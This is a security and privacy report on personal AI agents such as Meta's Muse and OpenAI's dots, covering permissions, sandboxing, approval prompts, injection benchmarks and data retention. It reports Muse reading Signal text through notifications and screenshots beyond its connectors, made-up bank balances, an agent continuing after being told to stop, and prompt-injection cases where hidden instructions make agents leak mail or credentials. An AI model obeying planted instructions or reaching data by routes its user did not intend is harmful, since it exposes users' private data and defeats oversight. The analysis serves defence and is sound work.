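The Signal case has better evidence because outsiders tried to reproduce it. On 18 November, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal Meta posts. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that one post came from an employee whose Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that on Android, Muse had permission to read push notifications by default.

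According to Paul, Reuters then ran tests with help from Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches AI's social effects. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. Muse bypassed its connectors on an Android phone, where it took the text from notifications, and on an Apple laptop, where it combined Accessibility with screenshots.

Constantin notes in *'An extreme privacy violation'* (2026) that the same requests failed on an iPhone. iPhone apps ordinarily have no general way to read each other's notifications or windows. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that the tests don't show that Muse broke Signal's encryption.

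The testers asked for the messages, whereas the employee got an unprompted reminder. The tests make her account much more plausible by showing that the route exists, but they don't prove that Muse used it on her phone.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. It told Fortune that notification access on Android is opt-in and not specific to Muse. Meta said Mac users must allow both accessibility and screen recording permissions, then confirm on a settings screen.

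These statements may be accurate without answering the complaint. Paul reports that Muse used permissions granted during its initial setup. Somebody who taps through that setup could agree to notification access without realising that it covers their private messages. The colleague's "by default" and Meta's "opt-in" might describe the same screen. A video of the setup on a newly reset Android phone would show what Meta asks and how clearly. The video would need to show the public app because Meta says its employees have access to different versions.

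Users can check their own phones more easily. Android's settings list every app with notification access, and users can turn off Muse's access there. Users who want to keep Muse can also set Signal to leave names and message text out of its notifications, so Muse can't read them there.

Permissions don't explain all the posts. Another employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it told him his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to another user. A member of Meta's AI team said built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions had led the model to make things up. Ma's article says the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Reuters couldn't establish whether the information was real.

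Meta could search its records for a user who had those two balances at the time. A match would be strong evidence of a leak between accounts. If the records were complete and contained no match, it would be more likely that the AI made the balances up. Meta doesn't appear to have published the results of such a search.

### Apple's response

Apple had already started to tighten these permissions. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, reports that Apple announced in early October that apps would get Full Disk Access only after "very explicit user action". Apple gave AI agents as a reason and said that backup apps need Full Disk Access. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called the claim about backup apps "nonsense". On his own Mac, apps including launchers, a news reader and an American football game had the permission.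 People who have already approved it for a game may not think hard before approving it for an agent.

Apple changed Mac app permissions in macOS 27.3 beta 2, a test version that appeared in mid-November. When an app asks for Full Disk Access, the default choice is now to give it specific folders. Anyone who wants to grant full access has to click through three separate warnings in red text. Apple also split a broad setting called Device Control and Data Access into Accessibility and System & App Protection Override (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). The Mac shows an indicator when an app uses System & App Protection Override to control another app. Users can also make apps ask every time they need access.

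Folder-level access could prevent a repeat of the Messages dispute. If a user gave Muse access only to a folder of travel documents, macOS would block it from reading the Messages database, regardless of Meta's own settings. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that the Mac now also blocks one developer's app from reading another developer's stored data by default, and the user has to find the entry in settings to allow it.

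The new rules apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it. They were still in testing on 17 November. Heer doubts that more warnings will help if they also appear for harmless utilities such as Unclack, a small app that monitors the keyboard to mute the microphone during typing. He also expects that Apple won't put its own assistant, Siri, through the same steps. Federico Viticci, a writer Heer quotes, is more hopeful. He thinks people may be more willing to use agents that they can confine to certain folders, if companies such as Meta and OpenAI support the option.

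### Running the agent yourself

Some people run an agent themselves instead of using a vendor's. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that users install on their own computer or a rented server and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Users choose which company's model it calls, or run a model on their own hardware.

This lets OpenClaw users check several things that users of Muse or dots have to take on trust. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code to see what it stores and where it sends data. Its chat history and memory are files on the user's machine, so after the flight request the user could open the memory file, see what the agent had kept and delete it. They would also need to delete any copies in backups.

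An agent's source code shows which tools the agent has, but the model's output determines when they are used, so a reviewer cannot tell from the code which files the agent will open. The reviewer also has to confirm that the installed version matches the one they read.

Unless the model runs locally, the text of the flight confirmation still goes to a model provider for inference. The user must then trust that provider instead of an agent vendor, and the provider's own retention terms apply. A local model avoids this, but it needs a powerful computer and is usually less capable. The user can check that the model is local by disconnecting from the internet and asking the agent to summarise a saved email. If it succeeds, the model must be running locally, although the test can't show what the software might send once the connection returns.

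Add-ons bring a different risk. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent follows using whatever access it already has. A skill presented as a calendar organiser could also include instructions to copy browser cookies and send them to a stranger's website. It wouldn't need to exploit a bug to do this. Users can read a skill before installing it, but a later update may change it.

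Owners can also expose their agents by accident. OpenClaw's control panel is a web server. If it accepts connections only on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, other machines can't reach it directly. An owner who wants to use the panel from a phone might open it to the internet. Without a password or similar protection, anyone who found the panel could read the agent's chats and give the agent orders. The vendors of Muse and dots are responsible for securing the machines their agents run on.

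On a Mac, this command lists the programs that are waiting for connections:

```
lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN
```

An entry that begins with 127.0.0.1 means that the program accepts connections only from the same computer. An asterisk means that it accepts connections on every network interface, so a firewall or router may be the only thing preventing strangers from connecting to it.

The operating system's permissions apply to self-hosted agents too, so an OpenClaw installation with Full Disk Access can read the same Messages database that Muse can. Someone who doesn't want to rely on those settings can run the agent on a spare computer that has never held their messages, photos or passwords. The agent can't read files that aren't on that machine, but it can still access any account the owner connects to it.

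## Isolation, approval prompts and hidden instructions

People who host their own agent have to restrict it themselves, while Meta and OpenAI build restrictions into the machines that run Muse and dots. Many of those restrictions exist because of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent reads.

### How hidden instructions work

A large language model (LLM) receives the user's request, the vendor's instructions and the email it is reading as one sequence of text. The vendor can label each part and train the model to ignore orders from strangers, but training only makes the model less likely to obey them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs".

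An agent can come across hostile text almost anywhere. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and web pages. The owner may never see the hostile text. For example, an agent that sorts the inbox overnight reads messages its owner hasn't opened.

An attacker can use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, reads text written by outsiders and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent without private data has nothing to leak, and an attacker has no way to give instructions to one that never reads outsiders' text. If the agent can't send anything out, an attacker can't collect the data but might still make it write a false summary.

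An agent can pass on information by email, but also by filling in a web form, sharing a file or inviting an outsider to a calendar event. Removing its permission to send email therefore doesn't confine the data if the agent can still browse the web freely.

### The Rule of Two and an email agent

In October 2025 Meta turned this reasoning into a rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

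- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's outbound channel because it also includes changes such as deleting files, which can hurt the user even if no data leaks.

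Suppose the user in the flight example asks the agent to find the confirmation and email the arrival time to their sister. This task has all three properties, because the inbox contains strangers' messages and private data, and the agent has to send an email. Meta discusses a similar hypothetical, "Email-Bot", and suggests a way to remove each property.

The user could remove A by letting the agent read mail only from a list of trusted senders, such as close friends. But the flight confirmation comes from an airline, so the user would have to add the airline to the list, and later the hotel and the car hire firm. Trusted people also forward strangers' messages and sometimes lose control of their accounts. The list therefore reduces the hostile text the agent reads but can't guarantee to keep all of it out.

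Without B, the agent can't access the mailbox, so it can't find the flight. Meta suggests this setup for cases such as a test environment.

Limiting C is more practical. The developer could let the agent write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. If the sister is the only approved recipient, a hidden instruction could still make the agent send her something embarrassing, but it couldn't make the agent email the inbox to a stranger. The developer would also have to restrict web requests, since an agent could put private information into an address. For a travel assistant, Meta recommends limiting requests to addresses that come from trusted sources, rather than ones the agent constructs.

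OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outbound network requests and disables or limits some useful features. The setting may be available on eligible personal accounts.

Memory makes the rule harder to apply, because the rule counts properties within a session, and personal agents carry information from one session to the next. If an agent reads a hostile email on Monday and saves part of it to memory, a Tuesday session that opens no new email may still contain the attacker's text. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's account of its own agents' security, warns that such an injection would load again each time the agent starts. A dot's owner would have trouble finding the injection, since users can't currently view or delete individual dot memories.

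Meta acknowledges that the rule works poorly for background tasks, where asking for human approval may be disruptive or ineffective. Personal agents are marketed largely for their ability to do such tasks. The rule also leaves ordinary mistakes and excessive permissions to other safeguards, so an agent that follows it can still send the sister last year's arrival time.

### How Meta designed Muse

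Meta published its account of Muse's design on launch day, just over ten months after the Rule of Two. According to Sheasha, Meta designed the system assuming that an attacker may be manipulating the agent, and tried to limit what the agent could then do.

The outermost barrier is each user's virtual machine, which runs Linux and has enough memory and storage for programs the agent writes. It separates one user's Muse from other users and from Meta's internal systems, but it does little to stop a harmful email because the agent needs internet access to do its job.

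Inside the VM, the agent runs in a container, a restricted section of the Linux system. The container also holds the user's workspace and every program the agent runs for them. Administrator rights inside the container don't apply to the rest of the VM. The container has its own file system and network interface, and Linux blocks some of its requests. For example, the agent lacks the permissions normally needed to inspect other programs' memory or reconfigure the network. A container is usually a weaker barrier than a VM because it shares a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so a kernel bug could let an attacker out of the container.

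Meta keeps the real credentials for connected services outside the container. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that Muse works with surrogate tokens instead. This should prevent a hijacked agent from giving the user's Gmail token to an attacker. The agent could still misuse Gmail during the hijack, because the system uses the real token for requests it accepts.

The classifiers that screen the main model's input and output also run outside the container, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't simply switch them off. But they estimate whether text is hostile, so they will miss some attacks and block some harmless messages.

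All contact with the outside world goes through a component called Sentinel, which Sheasha says the agent can't override. Mathrubhumi describes it as a second agent that stops Muse before it transfers money, completes a purchase or sends an email, then sends a confirmation request to the user's device. The request doesn't go through the main agent, which could, if hijacked, describe the action misleadingly or pretend that the user had agreed.

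Tailscale, which makes private networking software and has built a connection to Muse, published a hands-on account in September 2026. When the writer told Muse to work on another computer, a box appeared with that computer's name and "Allow" and "Deny" buttons. Muse prompts for confirmation the first time it connects to each device. The user can approve a single connection or grant standing access, and can revoke that access later.

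Tailscale writes that Meta's safeguards aim to keep Muse from combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A Muse connected to Gmail has all three, because it can read private mail, some of that mail comes from strangers, and it can send mail. Muse then relies on the human supervision that the Rule of Two requires, so the protection depends largely on how often Sentinel prompts the user for approval and how carefully the user reads each request.

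These controls cover Muse's cloud machine. They don't limit what its phone and Mac apps can collect, which was the issue in the Signal and Messages reports. They also don't hide the data from Meta, which the planned Confidential VM is meant to do.

### How OpenAI describes dots

OpenAI's design has several of the same elements. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate computer for each dot, secure sign-ins, user preferences called Custom Rules, and a separate check before a dot acts.

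To sign the dot in to a website, the user can approve a saved login or type a password into a form that ChatGPT displays. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, the form passes the password to the dot's browser without showing it to the model, and ChatGPT doesn't store it. This protection doesn't cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or puts in a document. The dot stays signed in until the website ends the session. A user who approves a login to check one bill may therefore give the dot access to the account for several weeks, unless they clear the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings.

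Custom Rules let users set preferences for what a dot may do. How reliable a rule is depends on how OpenAI enforces it. For example, a user might write, "Never email my clients without asking." If the model only receives this rule as text, a hidden instruction could cause it to make an exception. The model couldn't bypass separate software that checks each recipient against a list of clients, although the list might not include a client's new address.

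ChatGPT also has approval settings for connected apps. On eligible personal accounts, users can choose "Always allow" for some actions, which lets later actions of that kind go ahead without another prompt. This option isn't available for actions that need additional safety review, and a saved approval can't override the account provider's permissions. The dot's browser has a separate setting for website access. If it is set to "Always ask", the dot requests permission before opening each new site. OpenAI advises against using "Always allow" for website access.

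Because there are two sets of controls, the same action may produce different prompts. A dot could send an email through the connected Gmail app or by signing in to a webmail site and pressing "Send". The app's approval setting covers the first route but may not cover the second, which would then depend on the separate check before actions.

### One outgoing email

The email to the sister passes through most of Muse's controls. The order of the steps below combines Sheasha's description with Mathrubhumi's account of Sentinel. The handling of the token in steps 1 and 5 is a likely reading of both.

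1. The agent asks for messages about the flight. A service outside the container supplies the real Gmail token, and Google returns several emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction.

2. The agent sends the text to the main model. The safety classifiers inspect it and may flag the instruction. If they miss it, the model reads the attacker's text along with the airline's.

3. The model produces a request to send an email. In a normal run the recipient is the sister and the message contains an arrival time. In a successful attack the recipient might be a stranger and the message might contain other people's letters. The classifiers inspect this output too.

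4. The request reaches Sentinel, which pauses it and asks the user. A prompt that displays the full address and the whole message gives the user a fair chance to notice the attack. One that only asks whether Muse may send an email about the flight does not.

5. If the user approves, the connector calls Gmail with the real token. Google checks that the token permits sending, which it does, and delivers the email.

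Google applies the same test to the malicious email and the one the user wanted, because its sending permission covers any recipient. The VM and the container don't stop the malicious email either, because it leaves them by a permitted route. Only the model, the classifiers, Sentinel and the user can distinguish the two.

The log of a task may not reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that when hidden text has made an agent leak data, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. To recognise the theft, someone would have to compare the message the agent sent with what the user had asked for.

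Restrictions on where an agent can send data can also fail. Anthropic describes a case in which its agent could contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions led the agent to upload files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests tied to the user's own session. An approved mail service has a similar weakness, since it can deliver messages to an attacker as well as to the user's contacts.

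### VM escapes and the bug bounty

A VM escape happens when a program breaks out of its virtual machine and reaches the computer that hosts it, or other users' machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta engineers found several security flaws in the weeks before Muse came out. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach data in sensitive internal Meta databases, according to a Meta employee and internal documents that the news site 404 Media saw.

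Koebler quotes an internal post of 18 September in which three Meta managers described "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Meta began repairs on 27 August, 12 days before launch. The managers said the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the public had access. Engineers reduced the number of internal systems Muse could contact and limited the network addresses it could reach.

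Agents make this kind of flaw easier to exploit. An attacker normally has to run a program inside a VM before breaking out of it. Meta gives every Muse user a VM and an agent that can write and run programs, so an attacker can do that just by signing up. Someone who hijacked another person's agent might also be able to try to escape from that person's VM.

Koebler's anonymous source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Readers can't check how many. The internal post is stronger evidence, because the people who wrote it were responsible for the work and had little reason to exaggerate the problem to their own staff. Koebler adds that such security pushes aren't necessarily unusual before a major launch. Meta's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was proud of its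 work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up well, while a network filter it had written itself failed. It advises being most suspicious of components a company has built itself. At Meta, however, several of the flaws were in the standard Linux virtualisation software, and at least one was related to a KVM bug that became public in July. A vendor can follow common practice and still have to patch quickly when someone finds a bug in software that thousands of companies share.

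In late September, Reuters reported another, previously undisclosed flaw. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. The flaw could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated VM, where Muse keeps the user's files and credentials, whereas Koebler's flaws allowed movement out of a VM. Meta responded by strengthening its safety warning for Muse. The report is not evidence that an attacker exploited the flaw.

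The bounty's top reward of $300,000 is for an escape that reaches Meta's production systems or internal networks. That is more than twice the maximum for a prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests that Meta fears such escapes most. An escape could expose many people at once, but for one user, an injected instruction that forwards their mail could be just as damaging.

The researcher's report shows that Meta's bounty attracted at least one person who could find a serious flaw, but not how many similar flaws remain. Ten valid reports in a month, for example, could mean that the product is weak or that many skilled people are looking at it. Outsiders could learn more if Meta published the number of reports, their severity and how long each repair took. They would also need to know how much of the system researchers could reach, since researchers outside Meta can attack the public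 product but can't inspect the servers behind it.

A bounty also gives Meta control over much of what the public learns. The researcher can repeat the attack to see whether it still works, but users who haven't heard of the flaw can't ask whether it affected them. In this case, the public learned of the flaw from Reuters.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's usage data, which is the best published figure on approval prompts. Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, a problem known as approval fatigue.

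The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were reasonable. The rate at which people approve harmful requests matters more. Someone who refused 7% of requests at random would still let 93% of the harmful ones through. An experiment could measure that rate by placing a few harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones people approved.

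Software can approve most of an agent's actions and still block most prompt injections, at least in tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a separate model approved about 99% of the actions that OpenAI's coding agent referred to it and denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. They warn that it does not guarantee security.

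Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code act without individual approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often. They watched for trouble instead of checking each step. This could work for a programmer at a desk, but it isn't much use to someone whose agent answers email while they sleep.

Claude Code's users are mostly developers, so the 93% figure may not carry over to Muse or dots. Personal agents have less technical users, who might understand fewer of the requests. But a request to send a particular email to the user's sister is easier to judge than a long computer command, which can confuse even a programmer. The rate for personal agents probably depends on how specific the prompt is and how many others the user has already seen that day.

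Early Android phones offer an older comparison. They listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

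People had firmer opinions when they saw how apps used those permissions. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015) recorded permission use on 36 people's phones for a week, then asked them about particular cases. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. This favours prompts that appear at the time of the action and describe it precisely, as Sentinel's are supposed to. The smartphone studies can't show whether people would keep reading such prompts after seeing several hundred.

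The obvious remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted area where it could read files and change those in its workspace but had no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. A personal agent can't stay offline for long, because its main jobs are sending messages and using websites. But it can still read, sort and draft without prompts, and ask for approval only when something is about to leave the machine.

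Standing approval also reduces prompts, but it removes the check. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program in that language. A personal agent's owner could make the same mistake by choosing "Always allow" for email after a week of harmless messages, leaving one fewer check against the next hidden instruction.

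Some actions also happen before any prompt appears, so reading prompts carefully can't prevent them. Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let Claude Code run an attacker's code from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore the folder's settings until the user had answered.

### What injection tests have found

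Anthropic has published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer its newest model. Anthropic used the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Zou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

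In Anthropic's results, a single attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt to earlier failures, they succeeded in 5–6% of cases. These rates apply to one model with its defences, not to Muse or dots, which use other models with their own checks.

The increase is roughly what independent attempts would produce. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The measured result is a little lower, which may be because Anthropic rounded the first figure. A rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give about 6% after 100 attempts. Another possible reason is that some of the benchmark's scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

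Email lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort. If someone sends a hostile message to a million people whose agents read their mail, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would hijack 1,000 agents on average. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because agents from the same product run on the same model, and a message that works on one may work on most of them.

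Because anyone can open an account, an attacker can also test messages on their own agent, revise them until one works, and send only that version to the victim's agent. The victim's risk is therefore closer to the success rate after many attempts than to the rate for one. Vendors can respond by looking for accounts that seem to be rehearsing attacks and by updating their models often enough that a rehearsed attack stops working.

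Defences that look for instructions from strangers don't work well when the instructions appear to come from the user. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a malicious step among ordinary instructions. Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have stopped this, since there was no reason to doubt a prompt the user had typed. An owner who pastes a stranger's "helpful prompt" into Muse or a dot could create the same problem.

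A benchmark test also leaves out the rest of the product. Sentinel might stop an email after the model has obeyed a hidden instruction, so the whole system could be safer than the model alone. A personal agent may also face attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, such as instructions that stay in its memory for weeks. To compare Muse with dots, a tester would have to attack both complete products using the same tasks, number of attempts and definition of success.

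### Which controls an outsider can test

An outsider can test each control as a user, but the vendor runs the software behind it and can change that software without notice.

| Control | What an outsider can test | What the vendor can change unseen |
|---|---|---|
| One VM per user | Whether one of the tester's accounts can reach another | The virtualisation software and the network around it |
| Inner container | Which limits Linux reports from inside | The services outside the container |
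| Hidden credentials | Whether a real token turns up where the agent can read it | Where the tokens are and which systems can use them |
| Safety classifiers | Whether the agent obeys a harmless planted instruction | The classifiers and their thresholds |
| Sentinel, or OpenAI's separate check | Whether a particular action goes ahead without a prompt | Which actions count as sensitive |
| Approval prompts | Whether the prompt matches the email that arrives | The wording, and how long an approval lasts |
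| Custom Rules | Whether a dot breaks a rule in a trial | How the software applies the rule |

Attempts to break out of a VM could endanger other people's data, so researchers should make them only within the limits of the bounty programme. Other checks are harmless. A user could, for example, ask Muse to run this command in its container:

```
grep -E 'CapBnd|Seccomp' /proc/self/status
```

The CapBnd line is a hexadecimal number that encodes the powers available to programs in the container. If Sheasha's description still holds, bits 12 (reconfiguring the network) and 19 (inspecting other programs), counting from zero, should be off. A value of 2 on the Seccomp line means Linux is filtering the container's system calls. Muse relays the output and could misreport it, so it is weaker evidence than output from the same command on a computer the user controls.

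The approval step is easier to test. A user can ask the agent to email another address they own, then compare what the prompt displays with the message that arrives. If the email arrives without a prompt, the agent doesn't always ask before it sends. If a prompt appears, the user knows only that the agent asked before that action, with those settings, on that day.

When the agent ignores a planted instruction, the tester usually can't tell which control was responsible. The model may have recognised the trick, or a classifier may have removed the message before the model saw it. A vendor could loosen one control and the agent would still pass the test, as long as the other one worked.

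Reviewers can inspect some agent software more directly. Anthropic has released the code for Claude Code's sandbox, which runs on the user's computer, so a reviewer can read it and keep using a version they have checked. Anthropic warns that a tool on someone else's server can change at any time after the user approves it. An agent on the vendor's server can change in the same way. In the post on Muse, Sheasha describes the system as it was at launch and says that Meta will change it as threats develop, so the results of a September test may not apply to the system that handles an email in December.

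## How long data is kept and whether deletion can be checked

Deleting an email from a mailbox removes the account provider's copy but not the ones an agent has already made. After the flight request, traces of the confirmation email could be in eight places:

- The chat transcript holds the request, the answer and often passages from the email.
- Memory files hold what the agent kept for later, such as the destination. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which draws on Muse's internal instructions, reports that Muse also maps users' contacts, including people who don't use it.
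- Downloaded attachments, such as the boarding pass, stay in the agent's workspace or the vendor's file store.
- Screenshots show what was in the agent's browser. A picture of an open inbox also captures the subject lines of unrelated emails.
- Tool logs record the agent's searches and commands, sometimes with the results.
- Safety-review records contain prompts and responses that the vendor saves to look for misuse, along with its classifiers' verdicts.
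- Backups duplicate some or all of the above.
- Training sets contain chats that the vendor has selected to improve its models.

### One deleted email

Suppose the user made the flight request in ChatGPT and deletes both the email and the chat on 1 December. Gmail keeps deleted mail in the trash for 30 days. OpenAI has 30 days to remove deleted chats and files, except for data it has separated from the user's account. The original email and the chat transcript should be gone by 31 December.

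Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's memory FAQ, quoted in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete every chat, archived chat and file that contains it, clear it from the memory summary and disconnect any app that might supply it again. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

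A user who chooses "Delete and turn off memory" clears the summary but keeps the old chats. If they turn Memory on again before deleting those chats, ChatGPT may create new memories from them, so the trip could reappear in memory.

The boarding pass also remains if ChatGPT saved it as a separate file. How long screenshots are kept is harder to predict. When OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, the company kept deleted chats, browsing history and screenshots for up to 90 days, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025). Under that rule, a screenshot of the airline's website could last until 1 March. The rule may not apply to dots, but it shows that an agent's screenshots don't necessarily follow the schedule for ordinary chats.

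Part of the email could also be in a training set, because the exception for quoted text lets OpenAI train on what ChatGPT repeated in its answer. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, content that OpenAI de-identified for training before it processed a deletion request may stay. De-identified text is also harder to delete because OpenAI has removed the link showing whose it was.

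Starting with a temporary chat would have avoided some of these copies. OpenAI keeps temporary chats out of the user's history, makes no memories from them and doesn't use them for training while they remain temporary.

### What the vendors promise

The table compares Muse and dots with other agents and with two services that developers use to build agents. Microsoft publishes deletion rules for Copilot Studio, which lets organisations make their own agents. Manus, a general-purpose agent, describes its retention criteria in a listing on Slack, the workplace messaging service, where OpenAI has a similar listing for ChatGPT. OpenAI sets separate rules for its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The Anthropic entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

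"Not stated" means that the document in that row gives no answer. The vendor's full privacy terms might.

| Agent or service, with date of source | Default period | After deletion | Safety and legal exceptions | Consumer and business plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (launch announcement, September 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dots on personal plans (general ChatGPT rules, undated; memory FAQ, November 2026) | Chats stay until the user deletes them; not stated for a dot's computer | Up to 30 days for chats and files; not stated for screenshots | Legal or security needs; de-identified data | Business workspaces have their own rules |
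| ChatGPT business workspaces (Slack listing, undated; change of terms, May 2026) | Administrator chooses, with a 90-day minimum | Up to 30 days | Legal duties; preventing harm | Administrators control retention |
| Agents run through OpenAI's API (November 2026) | Until the customer deletes them; misuse logs last up to 30 days | Not stated | Legal duties; preventing harm | Service for developers |
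| Copilot Studio agents (undated) | Chat logs last as long as the agent; telemetry up to 29 days | Chat logs go when the customer deletes the agent | Not stated | Service for organisations |
| Manus (undated) | As long as its purposes require; no figure | Manus "will take steps to delete" content; no figure | Legal, accounting and reporting duties; legal claims; fraud prevention | Team owners or administrators also set periods |
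| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (August 2026) | 30 days for business customers | Not stated | Not stated | Consumer period not stated |

The Muse row is the emptiest, although Muse may hold a user's email, files and credentials. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) tells users that they can ask Muse to "forget" specific things. Meta doesn't explain whether Muse then erases the record or keeps it and stops mentioning it. Time reports that Muse also shares anonymised insights across Meta's system, and a request to forget might not delete those insights.

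The 30-day periods in the table don't all start at the same point. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days after the request, but the period for a ChatGPT chat starts when the user deletes the chat. If someone deletes a chat after three years, OpenAI may hold it for three years and a month.

OpenAI normally keeps deleted conversations for up to 30 days, but some exceptions have no end date. ConductAtlas reports that on 28 May 2026 OpenAI changed its business terms to let it keep them longer when reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. The API rules contain similar wording.

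Business customers also depend on their administrators, who under the same change can view, export and delete members' conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, removing someone ends their access at once, but their conversations may be kept, depending on the plan and the workspace's settings.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a vendor promises not to store inputs and outputs after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved API customers. Someone using a dot on a personal plan can't turn it on, but a company that builds its own email agent on OpenAI's models may be able to.

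Zero data retention keeps customers' content out of the logs that OpenAI uses to monitor misuse, and it overrides any request from the customer's software to store a response. But many parts of the API aren't eligible. OpenAI's services for running agents, holding conversations and storing files may keep content until the customer deletes it, even with the setting turned on.

Suppose a start-up with this setting builds an agent that handles the flight request:

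1. The agent sends the email to an eligible model service. OpenAI processes it and doesn't add the text to its misuse logs.

2. The machine that ran the model may cache encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

3. If the start-up uploads the boarding pass to OpenAI's file store, it stays there until the start-up deletes it or an expiry date passes.

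4. If the agent uses a connector on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the agent sends there.

5. The start-up may keep its own transcript, memory and backups for as long as its own terms allow.

The start-up could truthfully advertise "zero data retention" for step 1 while four other copies are kept for between a day and several years. A customer who sees the phrase should ask which company and which parts of the service it covers.

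Deleting all data immediately also makes some misuse harder to detect. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a security engineer, but together they look more like preparation for an attack. A classifier that processes one request at a time can't connect them.

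A hijacked agent can produce the same kind of pattern, for example by forwarding one private email a day. Each request looks ordinary, and only a longer record shows the leak. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives another example, an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

Anthropic required business customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it keep the records for 30 days, and acknowledged in a risk report that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It soon softened the rule with a new programme, under which business customers who want zero retention would keep the logs on their own servers or with approved cloud providers. Until the programme was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 without Anthropic retaining anything.

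### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. It compares a customer's prompts and responses across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only a short warning about what it finds.

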